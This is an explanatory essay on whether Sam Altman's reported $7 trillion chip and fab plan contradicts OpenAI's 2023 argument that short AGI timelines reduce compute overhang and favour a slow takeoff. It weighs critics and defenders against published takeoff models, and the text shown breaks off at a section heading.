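# OpenAI's compute overhang argument and the $7 trillion chip plan

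## What OpenAI argued in 2023, and what a compute overhang is

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that reaching artificial general intelligence sooner could be safer, partly because less spare computing power would then be available to speed up further progress. A year later newspapers reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the world's supply of computer chips. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, said the plan contradicted his argument.

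OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Building such systems takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to power them. The same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or support safety research, so developers have to divide them among these uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, models a lab at full speed as putting half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety.

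A timeline is the time until someone first builds AGI. Takeoff is the transition from that first AGI to much more powerful systems, and it is called slow or fast depending on how long it takes. Lovely notes that some people expect the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take months, weeks, days or even hours, while Altman has used one year and ten years as examples. Either the timeline or the takeoff could be short while the other is long. For example, AGI could arrive next year and much more powerful systems could take another decade.

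A compute overhang is computing power beyond what the first AGI needs that developers could quickly put to use, which could cause a jump in capability. It is also called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the standard case, in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software for one. Owners repurpose that hardware, and one system becomes many almost at once. In the opposite case, the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and developers have to wait for chips to run each further copy.

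### The argument and its standing

Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or late and that takeoff could be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. He wrote that "many of us" think the safest is short timelines with a slow takeoff. Short timelines "seem more amenable to coordination", and they seem more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". He favored a slow takeoff because it gives developers more time to find out by experiment how to make the systems safe, and gives everyone else more time to adapt.

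In this argument, the goal is a slow takeoff, and short timelines are a means to it. Altman wrote in the document's main text that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one and that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". The main text does not make the case for short timelines.

Readers' full copies of the document put the passage in the first footnote, attached to a sentence about society and AGI developers having to "figure out how to get it right". OpenAI's page has a footnote mark at that point. The footnote begins by listing lucky surprises, including that AGI will apparently need huge amounts of compute "and thus the world will know who is working on it". This helps explain the remark about coordination, since a few conspicuous developers can reach an agreement more easily than many hidden ones. One copy also prints the passage in the body, straight after the footnote mark,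 and repeats two other sentences as web pages repeat pull quotes. OpenAI may therefore have displayed the passage more prominently at first than in a footnote.

The passage is cautiously worded. Elsewhere in the document, Altman wrote "we believe" and "we want" when stating the company's positions. Here he wrote "many of us think", and he qualified the links between short timelines, coordination and overhang with "seem" and "more likely". He did not commit OpenAI to keeping the overhang small, so a critic who treats the passage as a promise is misreading it.

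OpenAI has not withdrawn the passage either. The version of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, saved in March 2026, has a notice dated October 28, 2025, which covers only "outdated information about our structure". On that day Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had completed its recapitalisation, which replaced the structure described in the 2023 document, with its cap on shareholders' returns. The notice is weak evidence about the rest of the document, because OpenAI neither reaffirmed nor retracted it.

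Altman went further in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2023), an interview published on March 25. He laid out the same four combinations and asked Fridman which felt safest. Fridman thought sooner was safer, and Altman agreed. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman called slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world" and said "we optimize the company to have maximum impact in that world". He also said that a slow takeoff is harder to get on longer timelines, but did not mention compute overhang as the reason. It is fair to say that Altman described short timelines and slow takeoff as something OpenAI was steering towards, but only the written passage supports the claim about overhang.

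### Two readings of "overhang"

Altman did not define the term, and people who discussed the document online in 2023 interpreted the term in two opposite ways.

Some people took him to be talking about delay. Chips improve and accumulate whether or not anyone is making progress towards AGI. One participant suggested that if researchers put off the work for ten years, the hardware might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. On this reading, the overhang is the compute that accumulates while researchers wait, so there is less of it if timelines are short.

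Suppose a lab's compute doubles every year, and a stretch of research would take twelve months if the lab began today. If the lab first pauses for a year, it restarts with twice the compute and finishes the same research in about seven months. The timeline is longer, because the lab finishes seven months later than it would have without the pause, but the takeoff is faster, because the research itself takes little more than half as long. This calculation leaves out new ideas, money and help from AI systems themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes the same mechanism in a fuller model, where installed compute keeps growing whatever the lab does, so a lab that pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute.

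Whether faster progress after a pause does harm depends on what people would have learned in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats a pause of δ months, beginning in month z, as a loss of research capacity equal to e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz), where γ is the rate at which compute grows. The lab has to make up this loss afterwards, but it crosses the later milestones faster because it has more compute. In a worked case where research produces no safety knowledge, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, because it reduces later exposure to danger by more than the waiting adds. Altman assumed the opposite, that time during takeoff teaches developers a good deal about safety, and his argument depends on that assumption.

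Undiscovered ideas may also pile up during a delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander guessed at OpenAI's reasoning without having asked the company. His guess was that if researchers work hard now, they will find most of the efficient algorithms, and compute will become the bottleneck. Compute grows slowly and visibly, since a company that has just spent $100 million on giant computers needs a while to gather $1 billion for the next ones. If researchers hold back, an AI somewhat smarter than people could find the missing algorithms itself and improve rapidly on existing machines. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines the term similarly, as a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, which separates the term's meanings, adds a version that starts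 after AGI, which it defines as the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design trained with the same amount of compute. Under this definition, the post argues, shorter timelines do imply less overhang.

Other participants defined the overhang as compute that developers have not yet reached because their spending can still rise. On this headroom reading, very short timelines mean a *larger* overhang. Developers in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on compute. If AGI came very soon, most of that room would remain, and its owners could then add more chips than they had used to build it. On longer timelines, developers are more likely to reach the limit of what anyone can afford before AGI arrives, leaving less to add afterwards.

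*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives this second view some support. In that model, raising investment makes takeoff significantly faster if investment has not peaked before takeoff begins, as on short timelines. If investment has already peaked, earlier investment does not change takeoff's top speed. The largest overhang in the model is unexploited software efficiency, which is larger than the compute overhang and which developers would use up fastest.

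Altman must have meant something close to the delay reading, because his sentence is true only on that reading. The headroom reading is better understood as an objection to him. He may have been right about the compute that waiting creates but overlooked the compute that money could still buy. People can reach either verdict on the later charge of contradiction if they don't specify which overhang they mean.

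Another proposal in the same document fits poorly with the worry about delay. Altman wrote that the leading developers might one day need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" that goes into new models. If developers limited the compute they used while the world's stock of chips kept growing, they would create an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Altman did not strictly contradict himself, because he was writing about a possible later step, but he did not say what should happen to the idle chips.

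### The fuller case, and its conditions

Later in 2023 Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz, who did not work at OpenAI and were not in touch with its leaders, tried to write out the strongest version of the position, though neither fully accepted it. They conceded that a slow takeoff with long timelines would be better still, because people would have more time before it began. The case for short timelines depends on the claim that they make a slow takeoff more likely.

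Their main reason was coordination. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading labs, all Western, and most accepted that AI posed serious risks. With time, more labs would probably catch up, including Chinese ones, and the newcomers might be less cautious. AI development might also come to need less compute, which would make it harder to see who was doing it. They also thought it plausible that the compute overhang was smaller in 2023 than it would be later.

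Even if all of that is right, the time that hurrying adds to the takeoff has to be worth more than the time it takes away before AGI. Suppose hurrying takes away *a* months before AGI and adds *b* months to the takeoff, and a month during takeoff is worth *v* months now. Hurrying is worthwhile only if *v* × *b* is greater than *a*. If it takes away a year and adds six months, *v* must be greater than 2. Hadshar and Lintz gave reasons for thinking *v* could be high. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments often regulate only after they have something to respond to, and people adapt to a technology partly by using it. The last condition was that the path be survivable at all, which in their account meant that developers could slow down together once the danger was plain and could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. They said they understood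 this part of the argument least well.

Alexander doubted that the exchange was worthwhile. The safety researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems, and one told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. He also noted that rivals had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months, so moving fast had shortened everyone's timelines without giving OpenAI a lasting lead. The plan also depended on companies and governments behaving well later, when the stakes and profits would be higher.

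Others disputed that a company can arrange a slow takeoff. Nate Soares, who commented on a draft of the document at Altman's invitation, wrote in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* that he did not expect the steady release of new systems to smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw. A critic of Hadshar and Lintz argued that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, though companies can bring AGI forward somewhat. One participant in the discussions preferred long timelines with a fast takeoff, arguing that researchers would have longer to solve the technical problem and that a slow takeoff would give competitors more time to push each other into releasing unsafe models.

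One commenter would not have been surprised if the reasoning was an after-the-fact justification for what Altman wanted to do anyway. The commenter also thought that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse. The suspicion about motive may be correct, but it doesn't affect whether delay creates an overhang.

Hadshar and Lintz wrote that the case could depend on several points, including whether the overhang would grow or shrink over time. They said a moratorium on large training runs, an advance in computing technology, or a sudden increase in the capital available for compute could make it jump.

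## The reported $7 trillion chip plan and the charge of contradiction

In the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, Altman was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars for two planned companies, one to make AI chips and another to make an AI device. In Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), people familiar with the matter said the chip company, code-named Tigris, would compete with Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Cheaper chips would also lower OpenAI's cost of running ChatGPT.

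Altman resumed the chip project when he returned to OpenAI, and it grew. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) reported in January that he now wanted a global network of fabs, the factories that make chips. Other large technology companies usually design their own chips and pay a manufacturer to produce them, because a single advanced fab can cost tens of billions of dollars. Altman had discussed $8 billion to $10 billion with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. He feared that a chip shortage would keep people from using AI widely, and thought the industry had to act at once to have enough chips by the end of the decade.

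On February 8, 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's capacity to make chips and generate power. The project would cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Robert Wright noted in NonZero Newsletter that the Journal had this figure from one unnamed source. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*, Middle Eastern investors would provide money, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would build and run the fabs, and OpenAI would be one of their main customers.

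Worldwide chip sales were $527 billion in 2023, according to Liedtke (2024, *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*). Seven trillion dollars is about 13 times that.

### What the $7 trillion was for

Many people thought Altman was trying to raise $7 trillion. But the following week Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Altman had privately described the figure as the total that all participants would need to invest over a period of years, in everything from land and power for data centres to making the chips. Palazzolo did not think the number was necessarily crazy. That same week Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said that the world would need $1 trillion of new data centres within four or five years.

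Later reporting on the fabs fits her account. The New York Times interviewed nine people close to the talks for an article that the Oman Observer also ran, as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Two people briefed on a meeting at TSMC's headquarters said Altman had told executives there that his vision would take $7 trillion, many years, 36 new fabs and additional data centres. A fab can cost as much as $43 billion, so 36 would cost up to about $1.5 trillion, leaving more than three quarters of the money for other things. One of the two people said TSMC's executives found the idea absurd and took to calling Altman a "podcasting bro".

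Palazzolo did not say how many years Altman had in mind. Over ten years, the spending would average $700 billion a year, about a third more than the world spent on chips in 2023, though some of it would go to land and power. The annual figure is far less startling than $7 trillion, but the build-out would still be very large.

OpenAI went further than Palazzolo when a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects and was exploring something "on the scale of hundreds of billions". She added that the world's AI infrastructure could cost trillions over several decades. This is hard to reconcile with the nine people's account, in which Altman proposed a joint multitrillion-dollar effort and only later scaled it down to hundreds of billions. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the trillions were ever OpenAI's project. That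 difference matters little to the overhang argument, which depends on how many chips would be added to the world's compute and how soon, regardless of who pays for them.

### Altman's public answers

On February 7, the day before the Journal's report, Altman wrote on X that the world needed more fabs, energy and data centres than people were planning to build. Bisnow's *OpenAI Head Sam Altman Seeks $7T For Huge AI Initiative* (2024) reproduces the post. According to Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race*, he added that such building was "crucial to economic competitiveness".

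The report drew much mockery and some criticism, which Daniel (2024) collected in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*. The investor Sam Lessin called the plan "showmanship". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, worried about the water and rare earth minerals it would use. On February 11 Altman replied on X that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or "write Substacks" (online newsletters) about why it would fail.

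Altman's reply addressed people who expected him to fail, but those who wrote about overhang worried more about what would happen if he succeeded. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, came closer to their concern when he asked in his newsletter, "What's the rush?" OpenAI had given an answer in its 2023 document, that hurrying would leave less of an overhang, but Altman did not repeat it.

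Altman spoke about the plan again on February 21, at an Intel event. Liedtke reports that he dodged a question about whether he was trying to raise $7 trillion, said the "kernel of truth" was that the world would need a lot more chips for AI, and added that he did not have numbers yet. According to Fierce Sensors' *OpenAI CEO Altman again invokes need for oversight of AI*, he also said that one can always find an anonymous source to say something. He defended the build-out on the grounds of demand and competitiveness, and did not mention overhang or takeoff in any of these statements.

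### More chips, more overhang

Garrison Lovely published his criticism in his newsletter, Obsolete, the day after the Journal's report. He took Altman's 2023 argument to be about the compute that accumulates during a delay.

A chip build-out could have the same effect without any delay. Suppose AGI is two years away and the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. When AGI arrives, developers will have four times as much compute as they have today. If a build-out makes the stock double every eight months instead, they will have eight times as much, a level that would take three years to reach at the old rate. More compute would be left over once the first AGI was running. The example holds the date of AGI fixed, although extra chips would probably bring it forward.

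Lovely's argument also depends on how much compute AGI needs. He thought training a human-level system would likely take an unprecedented amount, close to the limit of what the economy and the technology allow. If improving that system takes still more, a chip shortage will slow the takeoff, and relieving the shortage will speed it up. But if the first AGI needs little compute, there will be plenty to spare with or without Altman's fabs, and the build-out will matter less.

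He reported that many people in AI safety expect more compute to do harm in two ways, by shortening timelines and by making takeoff faster. The case for hurrying accepts less time before AGI in exchange for a longer takeoff, so it would fail if a build-out shortened both periods.

Palazzolo's correction does not answer Lovely's point, which hardly depends on the size of the sum. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but noted that even one percent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. However, he did not estimate how much a given amount of extra compute would speed up a takeoff, and the effect of a modest build-out could be small.

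Lovely's second objection does not depend on overhang. Altman had written in the 2023 document that safety and capability often advance together, and that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. Lovely argued that cheaper compute speeds up development "without any necessary increase in understanding".

Lovely also noted that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the board members who had voted to dismiss Altman, had reviewed drafts of the document. He guessed that the chip plans had increased tensions on the board. Fortune provided some support for this, citing a person familiar with the matter who said that Altman's side ventures had complicated an already strained relationship. But OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with the company's safety practices.

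Lovely wrote that the plan was hard to reconcile with the argument, and that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear about it from him. He did not go as far as calling Altman insincere. Changing his mind would not be a contradiction, but the public would have had reason to expect an explanation, because OpenAI had published the original argument as part of its thinking on safety.

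### Overhang as a reason to hurry

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, allowed for the misunderstandings about the $7 trillion but still objected, more to OpenAI's reasons than to its view of the likely speed of takeoff. OpenAI had cited the danger of an overhang as a reason to build AGI soon. That reason makes sense for a company that can choose when to build but can't control how fast hardware accumulates, whereas a company that tries to multiply investment in hardware adds to the danger it cites. Mowshowitz wrote that someone could say both things, "but we won't believe you".

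He concluded that the plan invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy", which is too strong. Altman also preferred short timelines for the sake of coordination, which was Hadshar and Lintz's main reason too. Someone who accepted that reason could drop the overhang argument and still want AGI soon.

Mowshowitz wrote in a post that Altman "wants to build" the factories. A reader questioned whether there was a plan to criticise, replying that nobody knew what Altman wanted, only what he said he wanted, and that Altman was good at persuasion. Mowshowitz had himself remarked that Altman adjusts his answers to the setting. The reader's caution was reasonable in February 2024, when the $7 trillion figure rested on one anonymous source. It is less convincing now that the Times has reported Altman's meetings with investors in the UAE, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and officials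 in Washington. Altman was plainly trying to get a large build-out under way, although the $7 trillion may have been an opening bid.

### Building in the Gulf

Mowshowitz thought the location made matters worse. He wrote that the United States would be "utterly insane" to let the new factories go to the UAE, and that at a minimum any new capacity should go to friendly countries.

Altman probably did not mean to put the fabs there. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, he preferred to build them in the United States with Middle Eastern money. Ludlow and colleagues described a global network. In the Times's account, the UAE would pay for several fabs, but Altman and his colleagues discussed building only data centres in the UAE itself, because the country had electricity to spare. Mowshowitz's objection therefore applies better to the data centres and the funding.

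Jimmy Goodrich, an associate of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the security case in more detail in CSIS's *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*. His larger concern was that Chinese organisations might gain access to powerful computers in the Gulf that American export rules would keep out of China. His example was KAUST, a Saudi university that owns several supercomputers and has hosted researchers from Chinese universities with links to defence. He acknowledged that G42 had reduced some of its investments in China. The Times found similar fears among White House officials and congressional leaders. At a White House meeting in September 2024, Altman answered that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would.

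The location of the chips would affect how easily governments could coordinate a slowdown. Large data centres in more countries would give more governments a say in any agreement, and some of them might be hard to persuade to join. Location doesn't affect the size of an overhang, since a chip adds as much compute in Abu Dhabi as in Arizona.

Goodrich also thought that expanding supply so fast could overstress the chip industry and that, in the unlikely event it succeeded, it would create a glut. He was concerned about the harm to chipmakers, but a surplus of AI chips is also close to the standard picture of a hardware overhang.

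### Chip supply as a speed limit

Scott Alexander returned to the overhang argument in Astral Codex Ten after the Journal's report. If developers have already built the most capable AI that current chips allow, he wrote, AI can improve no faster than the chip supply, "which naturally grows pretty slowly". The argument depends on that slow growth, and Altman was now seeking a huge, sudden increase in the supply.

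Alexander wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI's good intentions because of the overhang argument felt betrayed. He did not say who they were or how many. He himself thought OpenAI was sincerely interested in safety, but only as far as that was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible.

He also tried to work out why anyone would want so much money. By his figures, GPT-2 cost $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million, and he assumed that each generation would cost about 30 times as much as the last. The table gives his February 2024 projection. He called the numbers very rough, and the GPT-5 figure came from a source he considered extremely unreliable. Each name in the table stands for a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and may not match the model OpenAI later released under that name.

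| Generation | Training cost | Share of the world's computing capacity, without growth | Energy for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $100 million | 1/2,000 | 50 GWh |
| GPT-5 | $2.5 billion | 1/70 | 1,500 GWh |
| GPT-6 | $75 billion | 1/2 | 45,000 GWh |
| GPT-7 | $2 trillion | 15 times the total | 1.3 million GWh |

Alexander estimated that the world's computing capacity grows about tenfold every five years, and algorithms also improve. Even so, he expected GPT-7 to need at least a third of the world's computers. If his estimates are right, a developer would reach the limits of the chip industry within a few model generations, and would then need on the order of trillions of dollars for fabs and power plants to keep going.

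Alexander read Altman's request as an attempt to have the factories and power plants ready by the time he needed them. If Altman didn't get the money, Alexander expected the same growth to happen more slowly, over decades, with many companies each adding some capacity. He preferred the slower growth because it would leave more time to prepare.

His forecast also raises a difficulty for the original argument, because it implies that OpenAI could never count on slow growth in chip supply. He expected investors to pay for each new generation of AI if the last one had been impressive enough, and "normal capitalism" to expand chip production to match. In that case, chip production would grow faster as AI succeeded, even if Altman raised no money, and it could grow fastest just as developers were getting close to AGI.

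## Whether building more chips contradicts the argument

The charge against Altman concerns the chip plan, so a fair test compares two worlds in which he runs OpenAI the same way but tries to multiply the supply of chips in only one. A commenter named Byrnes asked for this comparison in a LessWrong discussion of Lovely's article, after a defender of the plan had compared the real world with one that had no OpenAI. In the defender's alternative, investors ignore AI for twenty years while compute gets 256 times cheaper. Compute that costs $7 trillion today would then cost $27 billion, so there would be a huge overhang when someone finally trained a large model. That is a reason to develop AI early, but not to build more chips.

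### Two worked cases

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the first AGI needs 1 unit of compute and the world already has 3, but research ideas are the bottleneck because nobody yet knows how to write the software. If the research takes five years longer than expected and the stock of chips grows tenfold in that time, 30 units will be available when AGI arrives. The same amount will be available if the research finishes on time but a build-out has multiplied the stock by ten.

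Now suppose that chips are the bottleneck. Researchers know how to build AGI, but it needs 1 unit of compute and the world has only 0.1. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. If the stock doubles every 18 months, AGI is 5 years away and the next tenfold increase takes another 5. If a build-out makes the stock double every 6 months, each tenfold increase takes about 1.7 years.

The last column of the table gives the time from AGI's arrival until the world has ten times the compute that AGI needed.

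| Illustration | Arrival of AGI | Compute at arrival | Time until 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas scarce, no delay, no build-out | On time | 3 units | 2.6 years |
| Ideas scarce, five-year delay | 5 years late | 30 units | None |
| Ideas scarce, build-out | On time | 30 units | None |
| Chips scarce, no build-out | After 5 years | 1 unit | 5 years |
| Chips scarce, build-out | After 1.7 years | 1 unit | 1.7 years |

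If a lack of ideas is holding back AGI, building more chips does not bring it any closer and leaves the same overhang as the delay Altman warned about. If a lack of chips is holding it back, the build-out brings AGI forward by more than three years but shortens the takeoff by as much. Reality probably lies between the two cases, since researchers also use compute to test ideas.

### What governs takeoff speed

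In *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, Alexander referred readers to Tom Davidson, among others, for a more rigorous version of his own projection. Davidson had modelled takeoff in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measured it from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. His takeoff therefore comes mostly before AGI, while Altman's comes after it.

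The model tracks "effective compute", which is the quality of AI software multiplied by the computation a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20 percent system, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. Takeoff time is the size of this gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. With human investment alone, a simple version of the model gives about 8 years. The full model, in which AI helps with the research, gives about 5 years, and the median is about 3 when Davidson varies all the inputs at random.

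In Davidson's model, chip supply affects takeoff through spending on compute. He guessed that world spending would double every three years once investors grasped what AI was worth, partly because fabs take time to build. In the simple version of the model, developers cover the first factor of ten in effective compute by giving the largest training run a bigger share of existing chips. After that, effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, about 0.1 of which comes from spending, so the remaining three orders of magnitude take 7.5 years. If a build-out doubled the growth rate of spending, effective compute would grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and the same three would take 6 years. By this arithmetic, a very large build-out shortens takeoff by a fifth.

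The growth of chip production is not among the seven inputs that Davidson found most important. The compute needed to train AGI comes first, followed by the size of the gap. Most of the others concern research, such as how much it speeds up when the number of researchers doubles.

Davidson's results also show that earlier AGI does not always mean a slower takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he explained that if AGI is easy to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster. But if the difficulty of AGI is fixed, a slower takeoff goes with earlier AGI, because useful weaker systems arrive earlier and speed up the research. In his model, a takeoff two years shorter goes with AGI three years later. Altman hoped for early AGI with a slow takeoff, but that combination depends on how much harder AGI is to build than the weaker systems, which a chip plan can't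 change.

Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, mainly because so many AI systems could work on AI research.

### Running many copies

Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, because training processes an enormous body of data and a running copy processes only its current task. A commenter on Alexander's post gave the example of a GPT-7 that takes 100 million chips to train and fewer than 100 to run, so that when training ends, the same chips can run at least a million copies. The commenter added that the later the final model arrives, the larger this overhang becomes, because the model gets smaller relative to the resources used to train it.

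Davidson's best guesses imply an even larger gap, with enough compute to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time someone trains the first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, started from existing hardware instead. They estimated that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000. That makes OpenAI's output equivalent to the daily work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's systems.

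The critics' case is weaker when chips are scarce. Even if the world has only just enough compute to train AGI, the training hardware can run copies of the AGI when training ends, so there is a large overhang without any build-out. More chips would add to the overhang, but critics who think scarcity would have kept takeoff slow have to explain why a million copies wouldn't speed it up.

A defender of the plan on LessWrong estimated how much it would add, assuming that each AGI needs 20 chips. Without the plan, $900 billion a year of AI chips would add the equivalent of 2.9 million workers a year. With it, the commenter got 572 million and conceded that this was "kind of a fast takeoff actually". But that figure counts every chip as a whole AGI. At 20 chips each, the total is about 29 million, ten times the figure without the plan. Most of that increase comes from assuming that chips would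 get cheaper.

### Naming the bottleneck

Another defender, Zoellner, argued that the plan made a slow takeoff more likely. He reasoned that unused potential in chipmaking or nanotechnology is also a kind of overhang, so advancing every technology leaves less for the first AGI to exploit.

Byrnes answered with two thought experiments. If all the progress of the next century happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day, so hastening AGI doesn't always slow takeoff. And if everyone hibernated for twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later, but takeoff would be no faster. A slow takeoff requires a bottleneck, and people should then speed up everything except that bottleneck. In his 2023 argument, Altman treated compute as the bottleneck, so anyone defending the chip plan has to name a different one. Zoellner replied that he might have got carried away with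 the "everything overhang" idea.

Even if research ideas are the bottleneck, more chips can help once AGI exists, because they can run more AI researchers to look for ideas. Those researchers will also need compute for their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the compute that trains models, the compute that runs experiments and the compute that does the work of human researchers. Developers could run short of any of these, and building more chips would relieve all three shortages.

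In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether research labour can make up for scarce compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is high if one input can easily replace the other and close to zero if research needs both in proportion. Their baseline model found that compute and labour are strong substitutes. An alternative model, in which experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, put the elasticity at about zero. They warned that their data were limited.

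A build-out would matter less if the baseline is right, because AI researchers could then produce a fast takeoff with the chips that already exist. If the alternative is right, progress after AGI can go little faster than the chip supply grows, so a build-out would remove the main limit on its speed. The critics' case is therefore strongest if Altman was right that compute limits takeoff.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. They calculate how fast AI could improve through better software alone once it has fully automated AI research. The result depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each software improvement adds more than enough research capacity to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one, so progress speeds up. Using averages of earlier estimates, they find that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long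 as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, without any new chips. But for two of the three research fields behind those averages, the plausible range for *r* includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years in which compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI progress can already accelerate without more people or chips. They calculate that for this to happen, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 percent, though it has been rising. If they are right, compute growth still has a large influence on the pace of AI progress, but that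 influence could soon decline somewhat.

Some bottlenecks might remain no matter how many chips and AI researchers there are. Chan and colleagues mention training runs that last three months or more, slow real-world feedback in fields such as biology, and tasks that AI can't yet do. A defender who relies on these bottlenecks can support the chip plan and still expect a slow takeoff. But if the bottlenecks would slow takeoff regardless of how much compute there was, the overhang from a delay would do little harm, and Altman would lose one of his reasons for hurrying.

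### Other defences of the plan

The best defence of the plan is that early spending might use up a surge of investment that would otherwise come when AGI arrives. Suppose chips are scarce and, without an early build-out, AGI arrives after 5 years. Investors then rush in, the stock of chips starts doubling every 6 months, and the next tenfold increase takes only 1.7 years. If the rush comes early instead, and growth falls back to the slower rate when AGI arrives, AGI comes after 1.7 years and the next tenfold increase takes 5 years, giving the short timeline and slow takeoff that Altman wanted.

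There is room for a surge in investment. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could pay for three years of TSMC's capital spending. But Altman wanted to build fabs, which keep making chips for years, so output would stay high after AGI arrived. Fabs also take years to build, so without an early build-out, investors who rushed in at AGI would have to wait for them.

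Early spending could more plausibly reduce how much developers can later scale up training by using a larger share of the world's chips. In 2023 Davidson estimated that developers could still increase the share used in the largest training run by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that this factor would shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. Rapid growth in that share is central to his takeoffs of under a year. Bigger training runs reduce the room for such growth, but more fabs add to it unless developers put the new chips straight into training.

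A LessWrong commenter who works on AI chips argued that the danger comes from a stockpile of general-purpose chips that a new algorithm could suddenly exploit. The commenter expected Altman's fabs to make chips specialised for current models, which developers would put to work as each batch arrived, learning from any failures. Those chips might not be able to run a very different kind of AI.

Developers do learn more from chips they are using than from a stockpile, and few chips are idle now. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that demand has pushed up rental prices even for four-year-old AI chips. But a busy chip can still be part of an overhang, because its owner can switch it from serving customers to running AGI. Byrnes doubted that the fabs would keep to specialised chips, since their owners would make whatever was most profitable. If these fabs flooded the market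 for AI chips, others would make more general-purpose ones. The recent past supports him, since factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and developers could easily repurpose them for AI (*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*).

Zoellner also thought that the plan was largely aspirational, and that any growth it produced would have happened anyway. If Altman only moved planned fabs from one country to another, or put his name to them, he did not speed up takeoff. This defence is strongest if the plan fails or shrinks, because at full size it would have added a great deal to the world's chip supply.

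On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lovely's article also appeared, one commenter suggested that Altman thinks faster AI progress is good. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today may accept more risk so that those people benefit sooner. Another commenter doubted that most people would accept a 7 percent chance of extinction to reach immortality slightly earlier. Altman may still hold such a view, which would explain the chip plan without a bad motive but would also mean that overhang was never his main reason for hurrying.

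### Contradiction, tension and insincerity

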